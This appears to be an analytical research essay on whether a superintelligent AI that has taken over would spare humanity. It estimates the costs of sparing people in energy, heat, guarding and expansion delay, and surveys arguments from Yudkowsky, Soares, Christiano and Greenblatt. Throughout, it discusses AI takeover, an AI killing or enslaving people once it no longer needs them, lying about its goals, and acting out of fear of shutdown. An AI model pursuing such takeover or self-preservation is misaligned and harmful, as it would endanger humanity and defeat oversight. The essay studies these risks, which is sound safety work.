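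Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release some 2×10²² joules. That equals about eight days of sunlight on Earth's land, 33 years of humanity's energy supply, or 50 microseconds of the Sun's output. An AI with a Dyson swarm would gain almost nothing from burning the biosphere, but an AI indifferent to life would have no reason to refuse a small gain.

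This reply may not hold at first, when machines may be scarce. If a robot can gather ten units of energy a day in space and only one on Earth, the first robots should go to space. But robots that build more robots don't stay scarce for long, and once the better sites are full, the poorer ones become worth using too.

The same reasoning weakens the argument for migration. Ćirković and Bradbury assume that advanced civilisations will maximise the efficiency of their computing, which they call their most controversial assumption. An agent that wants as much computation as possible would use warm sites as well as cold ones. Software that moves to the edge of the Galaxy can also leave a copy of itself behind.

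### Where the first factories are

Yudkowsky and Soares add, in the companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, that the AI will start out on Earth, where it can use the oceans as coolant and turn matter into probes. Leaving these resources alone would delay its expansion. Mining companies similarly dig in Australia, even though the asteroids contain a great deal of metal, because Australia has roads, ports and power stations they can use. Robots would cope with space much better than people do, but they would have to be built first.

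By a rough calculation, Earth's industrial lead over space could last months or decades, depending on how fast a factory in space could copy itself. Human civilisation contains about 40 billion tonnes of metal. If a rocket delivered a 1,000-tonne self-replicating factory to an asteroid, the factory would have to double about 25 times to match that. At one doubling a year, Earth would remain the larger industrial base for about 25 years, even if its own industry stopped growing. At one doubling every ten days, its lead would last only about eight months.

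People on Earth would therefore have to live alongside the AI's industry for a while, even if most of it eventually moved away. In a comment on Soares's essay, Christiano says the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a much more important danger to Earth's climate than a Dyson swarm.

### How much heat can Earth lose?

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 1.2×10¹⁷ watts, and radiates about the same amount. A black surface of the same size would radiate that much at 255 kelvin, though greenhouse gases keep the ground warmer.

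Because radiated power grows as the fourth power of temperature, adding heat equal to a fraction x of the absorbed sunlight raises Earth's radiating temperature by

ΔT = 255 K × [(1 + x)^(1/4) − 1].

The simplest assumption is that the ground warms by the same amount, which gives the figures in the table.

| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Watts | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings from today | Warming before feedbacks |
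|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2×10¹⁵ | 64 | 6.0 | 0.6 K |
| 10% | 1.2×10¹⁶ | 640 | 9.3 | 6 K |
| 25% | 3.0×10¹⁶ | 1,600 | 10.6 | 15 K |
| 100% | 1.2×10¹⁷ | 6,400 | 12.6 | 48 K |

Feedbacks would probably make the warming much worse. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and a warmer planet has less ice to reflect sunlight. The 1% case adds 2.4 watts per square metre, while doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4. Climate scientists expect a doubling to eventually warm Earth by about 3 K, so the 1% case would probably warm it by nearly 2 K instead of 0.6 K. The oceans would delay the warming. At 25%, the added heat would take about six years to warm all the seawater by 1 K, although the surface would warm faster than the depths.

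Nuclear power and power beamed from space add new heat to Earth. Solar panels on the ground add much less, because Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they take up land. Binder (2026), in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, estimates that panels covering all of Earth's land would supply about 6×10¹⁵ watts. That is about 300 times present energy use, and a tenth of Forethought's more generous figure. Even a hundredfold increase in energy use would take a third of all land, about as much as farming uses now.

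Earth has plenty of fuel if engineers can make fusion work. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to release 1.6×10³¹ joules. That would sustain the 25% case for about 16 million years.

So heat gives a very large AI a good reason to put most of its industry in space. But heat would harm people long before it impaired machines. Computer chips work at temperatures that would kill a person, and 15 K of warming would raise the Landauer limit at Earth's surface by only 5%. An AI indifferent to people would move its industry when doing so benefited its operations, which might be too late to prevent that harm.

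### How fast could industry grow?

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if the world's energy use grew by 15% a year, waste heat would heat Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They take the 15% from AI's recent growth in electricity use and apply it to all energy use, of which AI is still a small part. At that rate, AI's own energy use would take about 40 years to reach the world's present total.

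Industry that ran without human labour could grow much faster. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder treats the economy as a collection of machines that make more machines. He combines US government tables of what each of 398 sectors buys from the others with figures for how much equipment each sector needs and how fast it wears out. This gives the fastest rate at which the whole collection could reproduce itself with present production methods. Binder then accounts for obstacles one at a time. The figures below assume factories that run around the clock with realistic breaks for maintenance.

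| What the estimate allows for | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, with all output reinvested | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers to replace the workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Using some of the output for consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

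If factories ran nonstop and reinvested everything, the doubling time would be about nine months, even with the delays. If energy use grows in step with output, reaching the 1% level would take 4.5 to 13 years, and reaching 25% would take 8 to 23. These times start from a fully automated economy that uses as much energy as the world does today. They exclude the several years that Binder thinks US industry would need to shift towards the mining and heavy manufacturing that reproduce fastest.

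Better technology could shorten these times. In the fourth part of the series, Binder designs a solar power system with thin, short-lived panels and finds that its output could double in ten days to a month. That figure covers only the power system. Free energy would raise the growth rate of an automated economy only from 1.15 to 1.5 per year, assuming the economy otherwise uses present methods and has dropped everything that served only human workers. Robots and chips have longer supply chains and may be harder to speed up.

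These are estimates of what is physically possible. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses provide very little information about how likely such growth is. Governments could limit growth to protect the climate, but competition would make that difficult. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.8 per year by reinvesting all their output. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

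Competition also weakens Schmidhuber's prediction. He expects many kinds of AI with partly conflicting goals to compete intensely. Even if most of them left for space, people would still depend on the restraint of those that stayed.

### While machines still need people

An early AI would have a practical reason for restraint, because it would depend on humans to run power stations and replace broken parts. According to a blog post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself. The specialised chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few key companies at each step and much of the know-how in engineers' heads.

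According to the post, an AI might be able to learn all this for itself, but it would be risking its future unless it tested every step first, and people would notice an AI making its own chips more easily than one lying about its goals. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so cares about surviving. An AI without such goals might not care, but it would also have less reason to seize resources.

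A commenter objects that the post overlooks obvious ways for the AI to reduce the problem, such as running on fewer and fewer chips. If chips fail at random after six years on average, and the AI can manage with 1% of them, it has about 28 years to learn how to make more. Electricity would be more urgent, because a power grid needs constant attention, though solar panels and batteries could keep a small system going for years.

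This dependence protects only some people. The AI needs the people who run power stations, mines and chip plants, and the people who feed and care for those workers. It also needs a climate mild enough for them all to work. But it could do without most of the world's population, and it would need fewer people as machines took over more jobs.

The AI stops depending on people once machines can do every essential step. Automating 99% of a chip plant is not enough if the remaining 1% can stop production, so the AI might still need some people when automation is almost complete.

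In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that AI would take over physical work soon after mental work, because an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot. Under the assumptions in his growth estimates, a $30,000 robot would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. AI Impacts points out that a robot with capable hands can still lack the skills to use them. That would slow the first robots down, but engineers can copy what one robot has learned to all the others, which they can't do with human apprentices.

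The AI might not need to hide its preparations either. *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the factories reproduce themselves about once a year. Companies would have commercial reasons to build such factories, so the tests that AI Impacts expects people to notice could take place openly, and the companies would pay for them. If energy use rose in proportion to output, the tenfold increase would account for more than three of the six doublings to the 1% level before robots replaced the workers.

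## What share of its resources would it cost to spare humans?

Once machines can do every essential job, an AI has no practical need for people, and sparing them uses resources it could put to other purposes. The amount depends on what "sparing" covers. The AI could leave Earth roughly as it is, keep people alive in shelters on a ruined planet, or scan their brains and keep only digital minds.

The table lists the main items for an AI with a full Dyson swarm.

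| Item | Amount | Share | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy for eight billion people | 8×10¹¹ W | 2×10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output | Physics, from a rounded 100 W per body |
| All the energy people use now | 1.9×10¹³ W | 5×10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output | Physics, from yearly statistics |
| Indoor farms lit by lamps | 5×10¹⁴ W | 1.3×10⁻¹² of the Sun's output | Engineering estimate |
| Ten AI guards for each person | 1.6×10¹² to 8×10¹⁵ W | 4×10⁻¹⁵ to 2×10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's output | Guess |
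| Earth's natural sunlight | 1.7×10¹⁷ W | 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | Physics |
| Lamps that replace all of that sunlight | 10¹⁸ W | 2.7×10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output | Engineering estimate |
| Expanding into space a month later | 1 month | 1.5×10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe | Physics for the share, guess for the month |
| Expanding into space a year later | 1 year | 1.8×10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe | Physics for the share, guess for the year |

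### Food, light and the planet itself

The 800 gigawatts in the first row is the energy in food that people have already grown. Growing that food takes far more energy, because plants waste most of the light that falls on them. Suppose that crops store 1% of the light from their lamps as food, that the lamps turn half of their power into light, and that the swarm turns a third of the sunlight it catches into usable power. Each watt of food then takes 100 × 2 × 3 = 600 watts of sunlight, which gives the figure for indoor farms.

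The share for natural sunlight comes from geometry. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere of radius d, Earth's distance, and Earth blocks a disc of radius r, so its share is

πr² / 4πd² = (r/2d)².

With r at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, Earth intercepts about 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky's MIRI essay about the billionaire and the $77, includes the same calculation. Earth's sunlight is over 200,000 times the food energy that people need, and most of it warms oceans, deserts and air. Forests and fish need that sunlight to survive, though people could live without it in shelters.

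Leaving Earth whole also means giving up its matter, which could be the largest sacrifice for an AI that stays in the solar system. Earth has only about 1/4,500 of the mass of the Sun's elements heavier than helium, but an AI that can't mine the Sun would be giving up half of the rock and metal inside Jupiter's orbit. Housing people in shelters instead would use only about a billionth of the planet, at 1,000 tonnes of material per person.

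### A gap that follows Earth

A swarm of solar collectors closer to the Sun than Earth would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. The collectors would orbit faster than Earth, so a gap that moved with them would move ahead of Earth. The companion to If Anyone Builds It says that a gap that keeps pace with Earth is physically possible but hard to set up.

One solution would be for each collector to turn edge-on whenever it passes between Earth and the Sun. At Mercury's distance, a collector orbiting in the same plane as Earth would pass between them once every 116 days. The zone where it would have to stay edge-on is much wider than Earth, because Earth receives light from the Sun's whole disc, which is 109 times as wide as Earth. At Mercury's distance, the zone is about 850,000 kilometres across, and a collector would take six and a half hours to cross it. Most collectors would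 have tilted orbits and would rarely enter the zone.

A hole that wide lets out about 14 millionths of the Sun's light, 30,000 times as much as Earth receives. So the usual figure of one part in 2.2 billion is right only if the AI catches the light that misses Earth, for example with more collectors orbiting the Sun just beyond Earth. That seems feasible for anybody who can build the swarm, but nobody has designed this extra structure.

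### Keeping the heat off Earth

Waste heat is also a problem, in addition to light. If a swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated its waste heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive as many watts of infrared as it now receives of sunlight.

That complicates Soares's claim in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the biosphere would freeze once an AI had wrapped the Sun in a Dyson sphere. Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight but would absorb nearly all of the infrared from the sphere. If the sphere had no gap, Earth would be dark and too warm, with its radiating temperature rising from 255 kelvin to about 278. If a gap restored the sunlight as well, the radiating temperature would reach about 318 kelvin. Earth would freeze only if the AI released the heat somewhere else.

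The AI might well do that for its own reasons. A complete shell at Mercury's distance would have to be at about 630 kelvin to radiate the Sun's output, which is too hot for ordinary chips. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes collectors near the star that send energy, perhaps by laser, to factories elsewhere. If those factories were beyond Earth's orbit and radiated only outwards, little of their heat would reach Earth.

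A sphere of solar cells around the Sun would radiate heat inwards, which would be a serious problem for Earth. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that such a sphere could leave Earth habitable only if it lay beyond Earth's orbit, and that even then Earth would need temperature control. Thompson, in *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, reports that large spheres of solar cells would warm Earth by 140 K. Taking account of the available material, Peters suggests a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would convert 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K, but would need 1.3×10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon.

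Careful aiming could allow a much larger swarm. A flat panel radiates nothing in the direction of its own edge, so a panel kept edge-on to Earth sends it almost no heat. If a swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated the Sun's whole output from such panels, keeping each one within 0.3 degrees of the right angle would hold the infrared at Earth below 1% of present sunlight. This idealised calculation assumes perfectly flat panels, but it suggests that the AI would give up very little energy and would mainly have to manage a more complex swarm that needs more upkeep.

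If this were too difficult, an AI could catch all the sunlight and light Earth with lamps instead. At the same efficiencies as the indoor farms, each watt of lamplight takes six watts of sunlight, so replacing all of Earth's natural light would take 2.7 billionths of the Sun's output. Lighting only the farms would take much less, but most other plants would die.

### The cost of guarding people

People who had built one superintelligence might build another. Soares argues that the first would find it easier to take humanity apart than to watch everyone closely enough to prevent this.

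Carl Shulman, a co-author of Forethought's report on lock-in, replies in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that several superintelligent "AI police" for each human would not use much compared with the human's own body, let alone a trillionth of the AI's resources. Suppose each person had ten such guards. At 20 watts each, about what a human brain uses, they would use 200 watts per person, twice as much as the body. At 100 kilowatts each, the high estimate for matching a brain with present hardware, guards for everyone would use 8×10¹⁵ watts. That is about a twentieth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the AI would have to put most of the computers in space to avoid overheating the planet, but it is only 2×10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's output.

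The AI could lose more from a small chance of failure than it spends on guards. Christiano, commenting on the same essay, guesses that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. If both numbers are at their upper limits, and "serious trouble" means losing half of everything to a rival AI, the expected loss from the remaining risk is 5×10⁻¹⁰ of the AI's resources, or 500 times what it spends on guards. Shulman's reply answers the worry about energy convincingly, but the worry about risk depends on how reliable the guards are, and all the figures for that are guesses.

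### Why delay is probably the largest item

Sparing people could delay the AI in reaching the stars, because it might have to keep its first factories from overheating Earth or leave useful land and materials alone. During that delay, the expansion of the universe would carry more galaxies out of its reach.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out how fast this happens.

1. A signal sent today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light-years.
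2. This radius shrinks by about one light-year per year, measured by present distances.
3. The volume of a sphere grows as the cube of its radius, so losing a small fraction of the radius loses three times that fraction of the volume.
4. A year's delay therefore loses 3 / (16.5 billion), or about 1.8×10⁻¹⁰ of what was reachable. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion.
5. A month's delay loses a twelfth of that, about 1.5×10⁻¹¹.

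Slower travellers reach fewer galaxies, but Ord finds that a delay reduces the number by a similar proportion at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. These figures assume that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating as the standard model of cosmology predicts. If it doesn't, these limits may not apply.

The losses are enormous in absolute terms. About three galaxies become unreachable each year, although some 20 billion remain. Bostrom (2003) counts wasted energy rather than unreachable galaxies, and cites an estimate that each century of delay forgoes at least 10⁴⁶ potential human lives in our supercluster of galaxies. Whether the AI would consider the delay a large loss depends on whether it looks at the total or the proportion.

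Delay would lose the AI more than giving up Earth's sunlight would, because delay reduces the total resources it can ever reach, and Earth receives only part of one star's output. Ord estimates that between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars are within reach. For an AI that expects to use them all, Earth's sunlight is less than one part in 10³⁰ of its eventual energy supply, and even a month of delay would lose it far more. An AI that never meant to leave the solar system would lose no galaxies by waiting, so Earth's sunlight and matter would be more important to it.

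Nobody knows how long the delay would be. Christiano guesses "more like a month than a year", and thinks people who expect AI to advance extremely fast should expect a delay of only hours or days. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that it would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

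A rough model shows why faster growth shortens the delay. Suppose that, to keep Earth habitable, the AI limits its waste heat there to 1% of absorbed sunlight instead of 25%, and so starts expanding into space with a 25th of the industry it would otherwise have. Catching up takes log₂ 25, or about 4.6, doublings. If industry doubles every ten days, the delay is 46 days and the AI loses 2.3×10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe. If it doubles every 14 months, the delay is more than five years and the loss is about a billionth. The one-month delay that Christiano and Greenblatt have in mind therefore fits an AI whose industry grows much faster than present production methods would allow.

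Christiano's range for the total share of its resources that an AI would use up by sparing humans runs from a trillionth to a billionth. At Ord's rate, the AI would lose a trillionth through a delay of two days and a billionth through a delay of five and a half years. The range therefore covers most plausible delays, although slow industrial growth could push the loss slightly above a billionth.

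Redwood Research guesses that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. It guesses that keeping people alive in shelters while industry wrecked the planet would take less than that, and that keeping them only as uploads, meaning digital copies of their minds, might take about a trillionth or less. Running eight billion uploads at 20 watts each would use 4×10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output. Storing them without running them would take even less energy. If each scan took 10¹⁸ bits, which is also a guess, all eight billion would fit in 160 kilograms of the diamond memory that Armstrong and Sandberg describe. However, Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would not accept it after thinking it over.

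The AI might lose nothing by sparing people for a few months if it had another use for the time, such as testing its probes. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or raises the chance of a successful launch by the same amount.

### An AI in a hurry

All the figures for delay so far assume that the AI values a galaxy in ten billion years as much as one today. Suppose instead that it discounts the future at a rate ρ per year, so that a reward t years away is worth e^(−ρt) times as much as the same reward now. If sparing people postpones everything the AI wants by t years, it loses a share of

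1 − e^(−ρt).

At 3% a year, the AI loses 1 − e^(−0.0025), or about 0.25%, of everything it values by delaying a month. That is over 160 million times the loss from cosmic expansion.

| Discount rate per year | Cost of a month's delay | Cost of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| None (cosmic expansion only) | 1.5×10⁻¹¹ | 1.8×10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.001% | 8×10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1% | 0.008% | 0.1% |
| 3% | 0.25% | 3.0% |
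| 50% | 4.1% | 39% |

The formula is exact, but a future AI's discount rate is a guess. Greenblatt treats an AI as impatient if it loses much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. By this formula, an AI with any discount rate well above about 0.001% a year counts as impatient, which is a very low threshold by human standards.

An impatient AI would lose more from delay, but Earth's sunlight would still be only 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy output each year. Once its swarm was finished, it could therefore leave a gap for that sunlight and lose almost nothing, though it would object strongly to slowing its first factories. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience also make takeover less likely, partly because an impatient AI has more reason to accept a deal now.

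### Rivals in a race

Competition can make a few days valuable even to a patient AI. Suppose that two AIs have equal industries that double every T days, and that they eventually divide the available resources in proportion to their size. If one of them pauses for d days to spare people, its share falls from a half to

1 / (1 + 2^(d/T)).

If an AI has a doubling time of ten days, a three-day pause reduces its share of resources from 50% to 45%. A 30-day pause reduces it to 11%, so the AI loses more than three-quarters of what it would have had. With a doubling time of 14 months, a one-month pause reduces its share only to 48.8%. How rivals would divide resources is a guess, and a war could leave the slower rival with nothing.

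If both AIs pause for 30 days, neither falls behind, and each loses only about 1.5×10⁻¹¹ of its resources to cosmic expansion. So both would gain from agreeing to slow down together if either of them cared even slightly about people. Greenblatt limits this exception to AIs that can't coordinate. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because one AI might gain a decisive advantage quickly. But a short fight could be even worse for people, since a few days could decide the outcome.

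The race might continue in space. If two fleets of probes travel to the same galaxies at the same speed, the one that leaves a month earlier reaches all of them first. But the later fleet could overtake it by flying very slightly faster. An increase in speed of about seven parts in 100 billion would make up the month over a billion light-years at 80% of the speed of light. An AI that paused to spare people might therefore recover the lost time through better engineering, provided that its rival didn't make the same improvement. *Space races*, a follow-up to "Eternity in Six Hours", considers the case where the competitor is another part of the same civilisation. It also examines whether it is rational to use much of the available resources to expand quickly.

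### An AI that has only Earth

An AI confined to Earth has far fewer resources, so the same items would take a much larger share. Food energy alone would take about 4% of the world's present energy supply. If the AI covered every continent with solar panels, leaving farmland to people would reduce its power by about a third. Limiting waste heat to 1% of absorbed sunlight instead of 25% would cut its power by 96%. These shares follow from physics and present land use, but how much the AI would want to build on Earth is a guess.

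The shares shrink as the AI's power supply grows. The food energy in the first row of the table would fall below a billionth of the AI's supply once it controlled 8×10²⁰ watts, which is about 25 doublings from the world's present supply. Reaching that level would take about eight months if the supply doubled every ten days, or 30 years if it doubled every 14 months.

A patient AI that was sure of reaching space could treat even the 96% as a delay. In the rough model above, it would lose at most about a billionth of the reachable universe by waiting. An AI that feared being shut down or beaten before it reached space could not count on making up the loss later. It would have to weigh the sacrifice against the power it held at the time, while people still lived next to its factories.

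## Does a tiny cost predict that humans would be spared?

An AI that controlled a star would probably give up less than a billionth of its resources by leaving people alive. Some writers think this nearly settles whether it would spare them. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) calls it "short-sighted and provincial" to expect a superintelligence to compete with people for resources it could easily get elsewhere, and adds that keeping people well would take almost none of its resources. The paper also points out that even selfish humans set aside large areas of land for conservation. But they do that because some of them care about wildlife, so the comparison assumes that the AI would care about people.

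### One rule and five agents

Let c be the share of its resources that an AI uses up by sparing people, and let w be the largest share it would give up so that they survive. The AI spares them if

w > c.

This is the earlier inequality with both sides measured as shares of resources. The table applies it to five imaginary agents, with c set to one in a billion.

| Agent | w | Does it spare people? |
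|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | No |
| Slightly caring | 10⁻⁶ | Yes, and it would still do so at nearly a thousand times the price |
| Hostile | −10⁻⁶ | No, even if sparing them took nothing |
| Values human-like minds but can make cheaper ones | 10⁻¹⁵ | No |
| Cares very slightly, and its value from resources levels off | 0.08 | Yes |

The fourth agent would give up a millionth of its resources to have eight billion human-like minds in the world. But if it can run simulated substitutes on 10⁻¹⁵ of its resources and values them just as highly, it would give up at most 10⁻¹⁵ to keep the original people, because that is all it would save by not running the substitutes.

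The fifth agent gets a value of 1 − e^(−x) from x units of resources, and it has 30 units. It is already within 10⁻¹³ of the maximum. If the survival of humanity adds a trillionth to its total, the most it would give up is the w that solves

e^(−30(1 − w)) − e^(−30) = 10⁻¹².

That is about 8% of everything it has. An AI whose value grew in proportion to its resources would give up only a trillionth for the same preference, which is less than c, so it would let people die. An AI whose value levels off would give up much more for a weak preference, but an AI with no preference about people has a w of zero whatever the shape of its curve.

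If killing everyone takes few resources, even a very slight preference for a world without people would be enough reason for an AI to do it.

### The billionaire who keeps the $77

Yudkowsky and Soares expect w to be zero, or to belong to something other than living people. Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault, who won't send a stranger $77, is about the first row of the table. His essay for MIRI adds that giving at random wouldn't help either. Arnault could make about 2.2 billion gifts of $77 before running out of money, but there are far more things than that to spend it on, so any particular one would probably get nothing unless he had a reason to choose it.

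Readers of MIRI's essay objected that Arnault does give money away. One of them put his donations at around $100 million, over a million times the $77 in the example, so a prediction that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. An earlier version of the comparison used Bill Gates and addressed this directly by saying that Gates gives a lot to charity, but for his own purposes, and still won't give the money to you. The example is therefore evidence against the claim that wealth alone makes a particular gift likely, but it can't show whether an AI would treat humanity as a stranger asking for money or as a cause it chose to support.

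Another reader pointed out that people are asking to keep something they already have, which seems easier to grant because Arnault can refrain from robbing everyone on Earth without going bankrupt. This is a fair point about any agent that objects to taking things from others. But an agent that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would not distinguish between leaving Earth alone and giving it away.

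A third reader imagined the AI answering a plea for mercy by saying that it has had many predecessors besides humans, including all the earlier AI models, and that if it gave humanity an Earth, they would all want one. Giving away a hundred Earths, at a billionth of the AI's resources each, would still take only a ten-millionth, so the total isn't much of an obstacle. The bigger obstacle in this story is that the AI has no reason to care about any of its predecessors.

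Developers might try to supply that reason, but Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it the goals its makers intended. He means caring that lasts once the AI is extremely capable and has reflected on its goals.

### Could people pay their way?

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if it gained more from trading with them than from removing them. The usual argument for this relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

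| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both save time, even though Freedonia is faster at making buns and hot dogs.

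This compares trade with leaving each other alone, not with conquest. Freedonia saves one hour by trading, so if Sylvania's land would save it two hours, it does better by taking the land. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land the inhabitants lived on. He also gives the example of horses, whose work was often worth less than their hay once there were cars. Comparative advantage didn't save them from slaughter. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* states the missing condition: nobody has to pay for what they can take, or for work they can force others to do.

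Even if a superintelligence didn't take what it wanted by force, it would trade with people only if they were the cheapest supplier. Yudkowsky compares such a trade to getting $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him a cookie. Arnault would have to value the cookie at $77 or more and be unable to buy one for less elsewhere.

By a rough calculation, feeding one person takes about 20 kilowatts of electricity with the lamps and crops assumed earlier for indoor farms. The same power would run a thousand machine minds at 20 watts each, so to be worth feeding, the person would have to do more for the AI than all thousand of them. On present hardware, matching a brain's computing might take from 1 to 100 kilowatts, so the person could be worth the power. The protection people get from trade therefore weakens as machines become more efficient.

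The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful, even about an AI that gives human welfare no weight at all. In one model, people produce zinc, the AI wants it, and nobody can stop the AI or escape from it. It can seize everything at once, which gives it S in the first period and only s in each later one, because people then have little reason to produce. Or it can tax them, take an amount T every period that is smaller than S, and leave enough for them to carry on. If it values a unit of zinc next period at δ times a unit now, it prefers to tax when

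δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, taxing is better for any AI with a δ of at least two-thirds. In this example, people are safer with a more patient AI, and Thompson warns that training AIs to care only about the short term could backfire.

People have some leverage in two other models. In the first, there are rival AIs, and people can move to whichever takes the least. In the second, the AI will have only one chance to take anything, and people can refuse to produce more than they need until it pays in advance, since it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

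The weak point is the assumption that s is small. If the AI's own machines could get 50 a period out of the same mine, the condition would require a δ of at least 1.2, which is impossible because δ is always below 1. Thompson again appeals to comparative advantage, arguing that the AI has better uses for its intelligence than mining zinc. But an AI that can build simple machines for simple jobs doesn't have to use its best minds on them. Refusing to work also protects only what people haven't produced yet, and not the land, ore and sunlight that are already there.

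Thompson also accepts that enslavement fits the model. A patient owner would keep people productive, but that falls short of sparing them in the sense most people would want.

### Why slight concern might be common

Christiano argues that if killing people gains an AI at most a billionth of its resources, almost any preference about people will outweigh the gain, so the debate should be about which preferences the AI has. In his comments on Soares's essay, he estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would spend much more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A billionth would be about $100,000 a year.

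In a later exchange with Soares, he made the claim more precise. He defined kindness as caring at least a little about whether existing weak agents get what they want. Humans seem to devote more than a millionth of their resources to that, and they are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has been able to study. Anyone confident that an AI will devote less than a trillionth has to explain why it would be at least a million times less kind.

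Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their inability to keep exact track of who their relatives were. Christiano thinks a list like this makes kindness in other minds more likely. If ten separate things each made humans a bit kinder, kindness can't depend on one freak event, and other minds will have their own causes of kindness. For example, an AI learns by imitating people, many of them kind, and its developers reward it for treating people well. He concedes that kindness would eventually disappear if training kept making it a serious handicap.

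This is a good argument against near-certainty but a weaker one for any particular number, because a single example is very little evidence about minds produced by such a different process. Christiano himself puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at around 50%.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* develops the idea that training on human writing leaves an AI with some concern for others. Most people wouldn't want an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it took few resources and carried no risk, and an AI might have a similar attitude to humans. The essay also argues that our treatment of animals may be a poor guide. Most species now at risk are costly or awkward to preserve, and farm animals suffer because they are useful. A mature superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would not have that reason to mistreat them.

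If c is really a billionth, the rule suggests that a wide range of w would produce this outcome. Any w from just above a billionth up to, say, a thousandth would keep people alive and still leave nearly everything to the AI. One commenter instead calls the outcome a fragile balance, because people would die out if the AI cared slightly less about them and would share power if it cared slightly more.

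### Payment from somewhere else

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them as part of a trade with someone who does care. Greenblatt gives this reason and a second one, that training might leave the AI with some kindness of its own. When a reader asked how much each contributed, he guessed 60% for trade and 40% for kindness.

The simplest buyer would be an alien civilisation that the AI expects to meet. A commenter on MIRI's essay compares humanity to an inherited work of art that its owner has no use for, but that costs a dollar a year to store and might interest a collector. The same commenter thinks that sparing its makers would take an AI few resources and would show other superintelligences that it can be trusted. Another commenter replies that people would be like rocks to the AI, unable to negotiate with it.

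Other proposals involve acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. For example, a civilisation that had kept control of its own AIs could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and give real resources to the ones that treat their makers well. An AI that can't rule out being in such a simulation then has a selfish reason to be kind. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is in one, and expects a reward worth 1% of what it would otherwise own, it should be willing to give up 10⁻⁸ of its resources, ten times c. The probability and the reward are both made up, and it isn't clear what evidence would improve them.

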